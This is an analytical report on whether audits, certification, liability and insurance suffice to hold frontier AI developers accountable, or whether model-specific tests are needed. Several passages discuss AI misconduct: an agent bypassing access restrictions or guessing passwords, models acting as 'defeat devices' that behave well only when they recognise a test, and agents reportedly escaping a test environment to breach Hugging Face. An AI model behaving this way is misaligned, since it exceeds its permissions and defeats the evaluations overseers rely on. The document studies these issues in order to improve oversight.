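# Does holding AI developers to account need tools made for AI models? A comparison with audit, certification and liability

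## What accountability requires and which instruments provide it

AI developers are the companies that train AI models and decide when to release them. The most closely watched developers build frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the current limit of capability. People use them to write software, draft bank memos and answer medical questions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how these models are built, tested and safeguarded as largely opaque to the users, insurers, investors and policymakers affected by them. To hold developers to account, these outsiders have mostly turned to existing instruments, such as audits, security certificates, lawsuits and insurance policies. Researchers have since built other instruments specifically for AI models. Whether the older ones are enough depends first on what holding someone to account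 involves.

### The parts of accountability

Much of the writing on AI accountability starts from a definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, published in 2007 by the public administration scholar Mark Bovens. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation that must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which is a body such as a court, parliament or audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

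In an accountability procedure, the actor gives the forum information about what it did and why. The forum examines that information, or the conduct behind it, and reaches a judgement. The actor can then face consequences, such as a fine, a court order or bad publicity. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same procedure in Magna Carta. The king was the actor and twenty-five elected barons were the forum. Any four of them could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, and if he refused, the barons could use force.

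Scholars have argued over whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some think that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens disagrees, because an actor who risks nothing is only sharing information. The sanction only has to be possible, so a forum that never punishes anyone can still hold people to account. Someone other than the forum can also impose the sanction. Ombudsmen, for example, often cannot enforce their own findings and rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

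The scheme applies to AI with little difficulty. In *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024), the actors include developers, the forum is a court, supervisor or auditor, and the consequences include fines. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) adds a rule of thumb for assigning the roles, under which anyone who contributed to a harm through faulty action is a candidate for the actor, and anyone harmed deserves a place in the forum.

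A test without consequences does not provide accountability. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 tools for auditing AI and interviewed 35 auditors. They found many tools for evaluating systems and managing standards, but far fewer for communicating the results or pressing a company to change something. The auditors often could not use their findings to hold anyone accountable.

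Even a good audit can carry only a weak sanction. Kun's example of accountability done well is a 2020 audit of pymetrics, a company whose algorithms screened job applicants. The company promised that its models met the four-fifths rule, a US guideline under which no group's hiring rate should fall below 80 percent of the rate for the most successful group. The auditors checked whether pymetrics ran that test correctly, whether demographic data had got into the training data, and whether a careless or malicious person could corrupt the result. The company passed. If the auditors had found a fault, pymetrics would have had thirty days to address it before they published, and the only sanction would have been publication. Bad publicity matters to a firm that sells fair hiring, but it is still a mild sanction, and the audit went ahead only because pymetrics cooperated.

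Houston's school district is an example of penalties without information. The district rated its teachers with a proprietary algorithm that linked them to their students' growth on standardised tests, and used the ratings to decide on merit pay and dismissals. As Kun recounts, neither the teachers nor the district could find out how the software reached a rating, so teachers had no reasoning to dispute and the district had none to weigh. About a decade passed before the teachers won in court and the district gave up the algorithm. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies on accountability for language models, calls liability on its own "punishment without proof" and transparency on its own "publication without consequence".

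The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *AI Accountability Policy Report* of March 2024 puts the parts of accountability in sequence. Documents, disclosures and access make independent evaluation possible, and evaluation feeds into consequences such as liability and regulation. On this view, a developer that publishes a great deal is still unaccountable if nobody examines what it publishes or nobody can act on the findings.

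### Evaluation, audit, assurance, certification and liability

Bogen (2025) points out in *Assessing AI* that people in AI policy often use the names of these activities interchangeably. This does harm because someone who hears that a model "passed an audit" may imagine outsiders going through the company's files, when the model only answered test questions for an afternoon.

An evaluation is a test that measures something, such as a dairy's check for bacteria in a tank of raw milk. The test yields a count, and someone still has to decide what count is acceptable. Evaluations of AI models measure what a model can do or tends to do.

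An audit is an independent examination of claims or conduct against a stated standard, ending in a reported conclusion. For example, an outside accountant might compare a tennis club's books with its receipts and report to the members. An audit may include evaluations, but it also covers records, procedures and interviews. Independence comes in degrees. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, distinguish internal audits, done by a company's own staff, from external ones. They note that outsiders tend not to see internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

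Assurance is the degree of justified confidence that an examination gives to the people who rely on it. A surveyor who walks through a house for half an hour gives the buyer a little assurance, and one who lifts the floorboards gives more but charges more. Financial auditors distinguish two levels, "limited" assurance and the higher "reasonable" assurance, neither of which amounts to certainty.

Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product or organisation meets a standard. In places that require vehicle inspections, an approved mechanic examines a car and certifies it as roadworthy. Other drivers can rely on the certificate without reading the mechanic's notes. The European Union has a similar process for some high-risk AI systems. A "notified body", an organisation designated by a member state, examines the system before the provider may sell it with the CE mark.

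Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying for it. If a badly wired kettle burns down a kitchen, the maker may have to pay to replace the kitchen. The payment comes after the fire, but a maker who expects to pay has a reason to check the wiring beforehand. Bovens makes the same point about accountability in general, which concerns past conduct but also leads actors who foresee a bad verdict to adjust in advance.

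### A coding agent, and who answers for it

Suppose a developer sells a coding agent. A customer types an instruction such as "repair the payment page", and the agent reads files, writes code and runs commands on its own until it has finished. It may meet an access restriction, such as a folder it has no permission to open, a database whose password it wasn't given, or a website that blocks automated visitors. The developer publishes a claim that the agent stops and asks the user whenever it meets an access restriction.

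The developer and its claim are invented, but a customer would have good reason to care whether such a claim is true. Because the claim uses the word "whenever", one run in which the agent guesses the database password is enough to refute it, while a thousand runs in which the agent complies would not prove it. People could also disagree about what counts as a restriction. A locked folder surely does, but it is less clear whether a comment in the code asking people not to edit a file does too.

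A claim can describe either a model or a system. The model is the set of trained weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, and it cannot open a folder by itself. The system is the model together with everything the developer has built around it. For the coding agent, that includes its standing instructions, the tools it can call, the filters on its commands and the window in which the user types. Under Recital 97 of the EU AI Act, a model is an essential component of an AI system but becomes a system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. The European Commission applies this distinction to agents, which typically contain a general-purpose model and count as systems because they usually have some form of interface. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that the distinction matters legally because regulators want to place different duties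 on model providers and system providers.

The value of the claim about the coding agent depends on where the boundary is drawn. The agent may stop because training gave the model a tendency to stop, or because separate software notices every refused command and freezes the session, whatever the model was about to try next. In the second case, the claim may be true of the product but false of the model, and another company that bought access to the bare model to build its own agent would not get that protection. Brundage and colleagues warn that the same model can also behave differently once the developer rewrites its instructions, switches on a new tool or loosens a filter, so a finding about one configuration may not hold for the next.

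Neither the model nor the system can be the accountable party. A model can produce text that reads like an explanation or an apology, but it has no money to pay damages and no business to lose. According to *Follow the Norm* (2026), AI systems are not persons with moral standing, although their increasingly human manner encourages users to treat them as accountable persons. If a forum decides that a model behaved badly, some person or company has to retrain, restrict or withdraw it. Kun therefore has the forum put its questions about an AI to a responsible party.

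Brundage and colleagues focus on developers because these companies control what AI systems can do and how they behave. An improvement at the developer also reaches the many products that other firms build on its models. A fair objection to this focus is that several parties tend to contribute to harm from AI. Chaturvedi and colleagues treat accountability as a relation across several actors, each with its own records to show. The company that trains the model has evaluation reports, the firm that builds an application has logs, and the organisation that uses the application has policies and audit trails. A customer who gave the coding agent an administrator's password would also have to account for that decision. The developer answers for what it trained, tested, claimed and released, and the other parties remain answerable for their own conduct.

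Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI cannot defend themselves by claiming that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The rule took effect on January 1, 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts reads it as shifting accountability from computers to the people and organisations behind them. Defendants can still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability. The developer of the coding agent therefore could not blame a break-in on the agent's autonomy, but it could argue that the customer's settings were the cause.

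### Borrowed frameworks and model-specific tools

The instruments that might hold this developer to its claim fall roughly into two groups. Borrowed frameworks were built for finance, software or ordinary products and later applied to AI. Model-specific tools are meant to establish what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The table lists the main instruments and the part of accountability each mostly supplies.

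| Instrument | Where it comes from | What it mostly supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Audit on the financial pattern | Borrowed from finance | Information about records and conduct, and a judgement |
| Bank rules on model risk | Borrowed from banking | Internal checks that a supervisor can question |
| Security certificate | Borrowed from software | A judgement against a fixed standard |
| Liability | Borrowed from the law on ordinary products and negligence | A consequence after harm |
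| Insurance | Borrowed from commerce | A consequence in advance, through the price of cover |
| Capability test | Model-specific | Information about what a model can do |
| Behavioural audit | Model-specific | Information about what a model tends to do |
| Safety case | Mixed | The developer's own explanation and justification |
| AI Assurance Levels | Mixed | A grade for how much confidence an audit deserves |

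The mixed entries don't fit neatly into either category. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in safety-critical industries wrote safety cases long before anyone wrote one about a language model, but the evidence used for language models is new. Brundage and colleagues propose four grades of audit, called AI Assurance Levels. The idea of grading comes from finance, and the second level corresponds to the accountants' "reasonable assurance". At each level, however, auditors would examine material that has no counterpart in company accounts, including several versions of a model and, in some cases, its internal workings.

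None of the instruments in the table provides every part of accountability. The borrowed ones tend to be strong where an institution backs them, such as a court that can award damages or a supervisor that can demand changes. The model-specific ones provide strong information about the model but usually lack such backing. Brundage and colleagues report that even when outside assessors get access to non-public material, the developer can substantially influence the timing and scope of the assessment and what the assessors publish.

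The same split applies to the coding agent. A certifier could confirm that the developer has a written procedure for handling permissions, and a court could award damages after a break-in, without anyone having observed what the agent does when it is denied access to a folder. A tester could observe that situation a thousand times and find that the agent bypassed the restriction in three of them, but would have no power to make the developer withdraw the claim.

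## The argument that AI models need their own instruments

Nobody would need the tester if the certifier or the court could find out for themselves what the coding agent does at a locked folder. The case for model-specific tools is therefore mostly a case about the limits of borrowed frameworks. It starts from five conditions under which those frameworks work:

1. A standard says what correct conduct is.
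2. The thing under examination stays much the same between one examination and the next.
3. It does not react to being examined.
4. The part that the examiner looks at represents the whole.
5. Past losses are a good enough guide to the risk for someone to put a price on it.

A grocer's annual accounts meet these conditions fairly well. Accounting rules say when a sale counts as revenue. Past invoices don't change over time or when an accountant inspects them. A random sample of them is informative about the rest, and the grocer's insurer has decades of claims for burglary and spoiled food to draw on.

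According to this argument, frontier models strain all five conditions, so borrowed frameworks alone cannot establish what matters about them, mainly what they can do and how they behave once people use them. Audits and lawsuits could still be useful. There are objections to each condition, and some of them are good.

### Unclear standards and constant change

AI auditors have come closest to a written standard in fairness, where they can use rules such as the four-fifths rule. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, contrast this with safety, where much research relies on the view that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". Even in fairness, an auditor can face two standards that conflict. The paper's example is COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to estimate whether a defendant would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica argued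 that it discriminated against Black defendants, because the rate of false alarms differed by race. The developer, looking at the same data, replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score went with the same likelihood of reoffending in every group.

One objection is that auditors often judge things they cannot fully specify. For example, a bank's accounts include an estimate of how many borrowers will default. No rule gives the number, so the auditor judges whether the bank arrived at it sensibly. The NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) suggests that AI evaluators might similarly appraise a developer's processes "when outcomes escape measurement". It draws on environmental and social reporting, in which companies attest to their best efforts, such as auditing their own suppliers.

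This answers part of the worry. A developer can also supply a standard by making a claim, as the developer of the coding agent did. But next year's auditor can check the bank's estimate against what the borrowers actually repaid. A careful training process for the coding agent produces no such figure unless somebody observes what the agent does at a locked folder. Goodman also reports a warning that certificates for social responsibility risk becoming "cheap talk" when it is unclear what the auditor examined.

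Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system may become misleading "within days or weeks", and that companies frequently update their systems without letting outside assessors back in. Even if a model stays the same, its users and the data around it can change. Vadlamani and colleagues cite this as one reason why tests before release give a narrow view.

Ordinary software also changes daily, and software auditors cope by examining how a company makes and checks its changes. That weakens the condition considerably, because frequent change calls for frequent examination, not necessarily a new kind of examination. But inspecting a change reveals less about a model than about ordinary software. A programmer who alters a payment page can usually point to the altered lines and test whatever depends on them. Further training can shift numbers throughout a model, and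 nobody can tell from the new numbers whether the agent still stops at a locked folder without running it. With a good change procedure, the auditor knows when to repeat that test, but a suitable test must already exist.

### The Volkswagen comparison

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting cars with software that recognised an emissions test. During the test the software altered the engine's settings, so that the car did well in the laboratory but polluted substantially more on the road. According to *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026), the agency acted after a team at West Virginia University, commissioned by the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, measured emissions from cars on real roads and found the discrepancy. Regulators then moved towards testing cars both in the laboratory and on the road and monitoring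 the gap between the results.

The Volkswagen case is evidence against the argument as well as for it. The car was an ordinary product that reacted to being tested, and the law already had a term for the offending part, a "defeat device". Other products have also behaved differently under test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) mentions smartphones whose software boosts performance during common benchmarks, and HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges in testing and began to reject them after a firmware update. If existing institutions can deal with cars and printers that behave well only under test, it is fair to ask why they could not deal with models.

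One answer is that the law prohibited the device and penalized its use, but did not reveal it. The cars had been passing the official laboratory test, and only a different measurement, taken on the road, exposed them.

The other answer is that an AI system can acquire a defeat device without anyone deliberately installing it. Ferrara defines such a device by three elements: a feature of the input that distinguishes a test from real use, a hidden change of behaviour that depends on that feature, and a better result on the test's stated criterion during the test than in real use. A model that openly refuses a request because it looks like a safety test does not qualify, because nothing is hidden, nor does a model that merely does worse on unfamiliar inputs. The definition does not require that anyone put the device there. Engineers did so at Volkswagen, but of thirty published AI cases that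 Ferrara sorted, eleven were engineered and nineteen had emerged from training without being deliberately installed.

Those numbers come from an illustrative sample, and Ferrara offers natural emergence as a working hypothesis because the researchers' own instructions to the model may have shaped the results of some experiments. Kovařík and colleagues recount an older case that is easier to accept. Researchers evolving digital organisms wanted to exclude those that replicated quickly, so they checked replication rates during particular episodes. The organisms evolved to replicate quickly except in the episodes with checks. The researchers had not programmed this exception, and presumably no one would say the organisms planned it.

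The difference matters a lot for accountability. Investigators of a carmaker can look for the engineers, the code and the emails. But if the coding agent learned in training to respect locked folders only in settings that resemble a test, the developer's staff could be honest and its records in order, and an audit of both would find nothing wrong.

Kovařík and colleagues work through the arithmetic of testing an AI coding assistant. Before testing, the evaluator thinks the assistant is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned. An aligned assistant always tries to write secure code, while a misaligned one would rather plant vulnerabilities. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant for 10,000 uses only if it finds no misbehaviour. In the first case, a misaligned assistant misbehaves at random on 1 percent of tasks. Its chance of passing every test is 0.99 to the power of 1,000,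 or about 0.00004, while an aligned assistant always passes. A clean record therefore lowers the odds that the assistant is misaligned from even to roughly 1 in 23,000.

Now suppose that a misaligned assistant can tell tests from real use and misbehaves only in real use. It passes every test, just as an aligned assistant would. A clean record therefore leaves the odds even, and another 10,000 tests of the same kind would not change them. The value of the testing depended entirely on an assumption about how the assistant responds to tests, which the test results could not confirm.

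Some gaming of tests is easier to deal with. In April 2025 Meta entered an "experimental" version of its Llama-4 Maverick model on LMArena, a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second. Meta released a different version to the public. Ferrara counts this as a defeat device too, but an auditor could catch it with no new science, by checking that the company tested the same model it released.

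### Samples and past losses

The grocer's accountant can learn about a thousand invoices from a random sample of fifty because the ledger lists them all. Nobody has a list of everything people will ask a general-purpose model. Teachers plan lessons with the same models that programmers use to write code, as Vadlamani and colleagues point out, and an average over both uses may not describe either one accurately. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for the wrong conclusions people draw about a whole system or company from examining one component.

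Engineers in aviation and nuclear power could reply that they have dealt with this problem for decades. They treat safety as a property of the whole system of machines and people, and they have established methods for analysing it. This is a strong reply, and it raises a difficulty for supporters of model-specific tools, because a capability test of a bare model examines only one part of the system. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside assessments of frontier AI already concentrate on the technical systems, often on the model alone, and relatively rarely cover safeguards, platform controls or a company's safety culture. The need to assess the whole system is therefore as much a reason to examine the organisation, which audits borrowed from other fields already do, as to invent new tests.

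Past losses matter mainly to insurers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that a car insurer can set its prices from a record of similar accidents, but that for AI risk there is "no useful reference class". Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers have responded by excluding harms from AI altogether.

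But Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about forecasts of catastrophe. Smaller losses are different, because insurers have covered unfamiliar risks before, and agents that delete the wrong files will soon lead to claims. Models change from year to year, so past claims will be a poorer guide to future losses than burglary figures are for a grocer, but they will still be of some use. A court can award damages without a table of past losses. Of the five conditions, this one is the weakest evidence that borrowed frameworks in general fall short.

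Given the objections, the case for instruments made for AI models is strongest when the aim is to establish how a model behaves when nobody appears to be examining it. Audit, certification and liability can still establish much about whether a developer follows its own procedures and tells the truth about them, and can make it pay for damage. Writers on AI accountability disagree about which of these gaps is most urgent.

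### Weak institutions or missing measurements

Some people think the main failures are institutional, and recent events support this view. After autonomous OpenAI agents escaped from a testing environment and breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, there was one outside investigation. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes its terms. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. These limits came from the terms of the investigation rather than from any gap in what the researchers knew how to measure.

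Narayanan and Kapoor give this position its most general form. They see AI as a normal technology, and companies cutting corners on safety as an old problem. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers did so until regulation made them bear the costs. The remedies included standards, audits, inspections, liability and certification, and "AI is no exception". They point to self-driving cars, where regulators revoked the licence of Cruise, which then fell behind Waymo, its more cautious competitor. They are also wary of what they call model-centric regulation. A model that helps to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is marketing or part of a fraud, so they would put the main defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and browsers. They call deception by models "a mere engineering problem", though an important one.

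Their later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, puts much of the blame on ordinary policymaking, which they think the United States has become bad at. They observe that people who agree with them about AI and people who don't both support transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, yet concrete federal action has not followed.

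This view explains the Hugging Face inquiry well, but it is less convincing about deception. Deception is an engineering problem, and until engineers solve it, an auditor cannot rely on a test that the model may have recognised. Liability has a similar difficulty. Investigators can usually trace the harm from a car crash to the product, but researchers still dispute what harm social media feeds have done, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay of 2025 concedes that some uses of AI will probably resemble the feeds. Liability would be hard to establish in such cases unless someone found a way to measure the effect.

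The NTIA's report of March 2024 tended towards the same view. It elaborated on an executive order of President Biden's, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. Goodman, its principal author, drew on more than 1,400 public comments and called the assurance system for financial accounting "an obvious referent" for AI. Commenters suggested, among other things, an oversight board to train AI auditors and assess their qualifications, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of US public companies. They also suggested an annual assessment of a company's controls over AI risk, attested to by an outside auditor.

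Commenters disagreed about whether cybersecurity practices were a good model for AI. Some thought them a poor model, some thought them broad enough to cover AI already, and others wanted to extend them. The NTIA concluded that voluntary good practice would not be enough and that government should require some measures, in proportion to risk. The report's eight recommendations covered guidance on audits, disclosure and liability, public money for people, tools and research, and requirements such as independent evaluation of high-risk systems and conditions on government contracts. Even the NTIA did not think that borrowing practices from other fields would be enough, since it also called for new accountability tools and research on testing.

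Other researchers prioritise new measurements. Kovařík and colleagues expect evaluations that ignore strategic behaviour to become uninformative as models improve, and they propose using game theory to check the reasoning from test results to a claim of safety. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to treat auditing as continuous statistical monitoring. For the coding agent, an auditor might set a maximum rate of bypassed restrictions, estimate the actual rate from live use, and report the probability that the agent exceeds the limit.

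Ferrara proposes holding a task fixed and varying one type of cue at a time, such as the wording of the prompt, the apparent identity of the user or signs that someone is monitoring. If behaviour changes a lot with one type of cue and little with the others, that would suggest a defeat device that depends on that cue. But Ferrara chose the legal term "defeat device" because it comes with strict liability and surveillance of products after sale, so people who ask for new measurements are also borrowing from existing law.

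Experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest why the two demands are hard to separate. They trained small neural networks to audit a model, and varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the model they could see. When the task was to estimate how differently the model treated two groups, extra queries and computing power helped more than seeing inside the model. When the task was to catch a developer who reported the model's answer to a different input, access to the internal layers was decisive. An auditor needs someone with authority to grant such access, and needs to know how to use it.

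Brundage and colleagues, writing in January 2026, would keep existing institutions and build new measurements for them. Private auditors would do the work under public oversight, with accreditation, an "auditor of auditors", and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. Much of this is a response to failures in finance. Enron and Wirecard show what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients, and conflicts of interest persisted even after reform. Frontier AI has few developers, so its auditors would face the same problem from the start. Brundage and colleagues also borrow from security testing the practice of searching for unexpected weaknesses, which a checklist would miss. They call for investment in research because the two highest of their four assurance levels are not yet feasible. Verma and colleagues likewise ask for independent,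 competent auditors and standardised, validated methods.

This combined position fits the five conditions best, because the borrowed frameworks fall short mainly on behaviour and do other things well. Its weakness is that it needs both institutions and measurements. Most of the institutions do not exist yet, and the measurements have their own problems.

### Unproven tools and company-designed tests

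Even if models need new measurements, the present ones may not deserve any trust. Brundage and colleagues list problems with the quality of benchmarks, with test material leaking into training data, and with whether benchmarks measure what people think they measure. The results of adversarial testing depend on the tester's skill. Ferrara describes the existing detection methods, including the new proposal, as "a research program rather than a deployable audit", and concedes that the proposal would miss any device that relies on a type of cue outside its list. When Goyal and colleagues tested their lie detectors on kinds of lies absent from their training data, more access to the model did not always help.

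The other half of the complaint is that developers often judge themselves. They run many of the tests and write the system cards, which describe a model's tests, limits and safeguards. According to Brundage and colleagues, these cards often omit the methods and sometimes do not name the outside evaluators. The evaluators depend on the developer's goodwill for access and sometimes for money. The coding agent's developer, for example, could test it on a hundred folders marked "do not enter" in capital letters and truthfully publish a score of 100 percent, even if the agent would miss less obvious restrictions.

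However, self-judgement also occurs with older tools. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification, even though aviation's safety institutions are among the most mature. The remedy, having someone else choose the test, is also fairly well understood. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. Ferrara's method needs only the public interface that any customer can use to send requests to a model, so a developer could not easily prevent outsiders from trying it.

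The objection that tools made for AI models are unproven is harder to answer. Frameworks borrowed from other fields have a longer record, but that record comes from company accounts, aircraft and food, and it does not automatically carry over to AI. A developer with faultless procedures may still have trained an agent that guesses passwords, and nobody has shown how often this happens.

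## Financial audit and bank rules on model risk

People who propose audits of AI developers are usually thinking of financial audits. According to the NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), the accounting firm PwC urged policymakers to treat financial reporting as "the gold standard" when they design accountability for AI. PwC sells financial audits and so has an interest in this view, but the comparison is still useful because financial auditors have had to work out what their conclusions cover and how much risk of error they can accept. It is much less clear that anyone could do this for an AI model.

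### The steps of a financial audit

Suppose the grocer now runs a dozen shops and wants a bank loan. The grocer's managers write and sign the financial statements. In each line they make claims, such as that the stock exists, the sales took place and the list of debts is complete. The auditor checks their claims about both the figures and the company's controls. In the United States a private non-profit body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules for public companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, recognises those rules as authoritative and oversees the process.

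The auditor first decides how large an error has to be to matter. An error is material if it could change the decision of someone who relies on the accounts, such as the bank. A common starting point is 5 percent of profit before tax. If the grocer made a profit of $2 million before tax, the auditor would look for errors that add up to $100,000 or more. A smaller error can still be material if it hides a bribe or turns a loss into a profit.

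The auditor next tests the company's internal controls, which are its procedures for catching its own mistakes. At the grocer's, the employee who orders stock is not allowed to approve the payment for it. The auditor picks a few dozen payments and checks whether a second person really approved each one. If employees routinely sign for each other, the auditor will have to check more of the figures directly.

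The auditor tests the figures by comparing a random sample of invoices with delivery notes, counting tins in the warehouse, and asking the grocer's bank to confirm the balance. The auditor writes to the bank directly because a dishonest manager could forge a bank statement.

The audit ends in an opinion. An auditor who gives reasonable assurance concludes that the accounts present the company's position fairly in all material respects. Limited assurance takes less work, mostly asking questions and comparing figures, and the auditor reports only that they found nothing to suggest a material error. If the managers refuse to correct a material error, the auditor says so in the opinion. An auditor who cannot get enough evidence can decline to give an opinion.

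### The audit risk formula

No auditor checks everything, so there is always some chance of a clean opinion on accounts that are materially wrong. Auditors call this chance audit risk and break it into three parts:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material error arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests also miss it. Auditors can directly change only detection risk, by doing more or better work. They therefore choose a target for audit risk, estimate the inherent and control risks, and solve for detection risk.

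Suppose the target audit risk is 5 percent. The grocer handles many small cash sales, so the auditor puts inherent risk at 80 percent. The controls are mediocre, which suggests a control risk of 50 percent. The chance that a material error reaches the accounts is then 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 percent. To meet the target, detection risk must be at most 0.05 divided by 0.40, or 12.5 percent, which means the auditor can miss no more than one such error in eight.

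This figure determines how much work the auditor does. Suppose that faults in 5 percent of the invoices would be material. At that rate, a random sample of 41 invoices has about a 12.2 percent chance (0.95^41) of containing no faulty ones, which is just low enough. If better controls reduced control risk to 20 percent, the auditor could accept a detection risk of about 31 percent and would need only 23 invoices.

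In practice auditors often record these risks as "high" or "low" rather than as percentages, and use the formula as a rough planning aid. But their judgements have some basis in experience. Auditors of grocery chains, for example, have seen many such companies.

For the coding agent, whose developer claims that it stops at every access restriction, inherent risk would be the chance that training produced an agent that sometimes continues past one. An auditor would struggle to defend an estimate of either 10 percent or 80 percent, because there are few frontier developers, each new model differs from the last, and no one has a count of such faults across models.

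Control risk is somewhat easier to estimate. If the developer has separate software that freezes a session after a refused command, testers can stage a few thousand attempts to bypass it and count how many succeed. The result holds for the kinds of attempt the testers thought of, but a more capable agent may find others.

Testers can reduce detection risk by running the agent many times, provided the test runs are a fair sample of real use. If the agent bypasses a restriction in three runs out of a thousand, 998 runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one violation, and a thousand runs of a program may well cost less than a thousand invoice checks. But if the agent recognises the test and behaves well, detection risk is 100 percent however many runs the testers add. With the grocer's figures for the other two risks, audit risk would then be 0.8 × 0.5 × 1, or 40 percent, which is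 eight times the target and the same as with no audit.

Multiplying the risks can also mislead. The formula holds only if detection risk means the chance of missing errors that have already got past the controls. For a mistyped invoice, this may be close to the chance of missing any error. But an agent that has learned to behave when it is monitored could get past the freezing software and the tester for the same reason. If the software and the tester each miss 10 percent of violations, 1 percent get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10 percent do when they miss the same ones. Financial auditors have the same difficulty with fraud by senior managers, who can override the controls and then lie to the auditor.

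### System cards as accounts, safeguards as controls

Each part of a financial audit has some counterpart at an AI developer, but the matches vary in quality.

| Part of a financial audit | Counterpart at an AI developer | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Financial statements | System card | Partial |
| Materiality | The smallest failure that matters | Poor |
| Internal controls | Release procedures | Good |
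| Internal controls | Technical safeguards | Partial |
| Sample of invoices | Test runs | Poor |
| Opinion | Audit report | Good in form |

A system card resembles a set of accounts in that the company writes it and outsiders rely on it. It also gives an auditor specific claims to check. But accounting rules require a company to list its debts, while an AI developer has much more freedom over which tests to report and how. Brundage and colleagues point out that verifying claims is of limited use if a company claims only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system". They think auditors should also judge developers against the law, the developers' own policies and good practice in the industry.

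Accounts also have cross-checks that system cards lack. In double-entry bookkeeping, the grocer records every sale twice, once as revenue and once as cash or money owed. Suppliers and banks hold matching records, so a manager who invents a large transaction may have to hide it in several places. A developer that ran a test five times and published the best result would leave no such trail outside the company, and an auditor would need its internal logs to find out. The nearest thing to double entry among the materials that Brundage and colleagues list for auditors is a developer's record of its computing power. An auditor could compare the amount the developer declared with the amount in its logs, and a gap might reveal an undisclosed training run. Their list also includes signed statements from management, which would be easy to copy from finance. Executives who had to sign a system card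 would have a reason to ask how the tests were done.

Materiality is hard to apply to AI models because their failures have no common unit. The grocer's auditor can add an error of $40,000 to one of $70,000 and see that together they exceed $100,000, but there is no similar way to add three opened locked folders to one invented legal citation. The same failure also matters more to some users than to others. An agent that opens a locked folder does far more damage if the folder holds a hospital's patient records than if it holds holiday photos.

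Internal controls are the best match, at least for procedures. An auditor can select ten releases and check whether the right person approved each one after seeing the test results, and whether the company released the version it had tested. Technical safeguards are harder to check. An auditor can confirm that a filter was switched on, just as they can confirm that a second employee signed for a payment. But the filter may itself be an AI model that catches some harmful requests and misses others. The auditor then also needs to know its error rate, and measuring that raises the same problems as testing the main model.

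Test runs are a poor match for invoices because no complete list of a model's uses exists before release, so testers have nothing to draw a random sample from. After release, the developer's logs could provide such a list for the uses so far.

An audit report on a developer could easily follow the form of a financial opinion. Brundage and colleagues want reports to state their scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning in a standard structure. The public might get a redacted version while the company's board receives the full one. Gathering enough evidence to justify the words "in all material respects" would be harder.

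### Audits that missed the fraud

Financial audit has also failed badly in its own field. Enron, a Houston energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts in partnerships that it kept off its accounts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved those accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and about $27 million for consulting, so an auditor who challenged the managers risked losing the consulting work as well. Enron was a small client for Andersen, which had worldwide revenue of more than $9 billion, but a very large one for the Houston partners who worked on the audit.

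In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers, inspects and can punish the firms that audit those companies.

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 when it emerged that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in Asia probably did not exist. The accounting firm EY had approved its accounts for about a decade. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, and had not directly asked a bank in Singapore about money that Wirecard supposedly kept there. The grocer's auditor makes that direct check by writing to the grocer's bank.

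The auditor's pay was part of the problem at Enron, and at Wirecard the auditor trusted evidence that had come through the company it was auditing. Neither failure came from a lack of measuring tools. Both problems could easily recur with AI, even with better tests of models. An AI auditor might hope to sell the developer security advice next year, or might read the developer's summary of its tests without running any.

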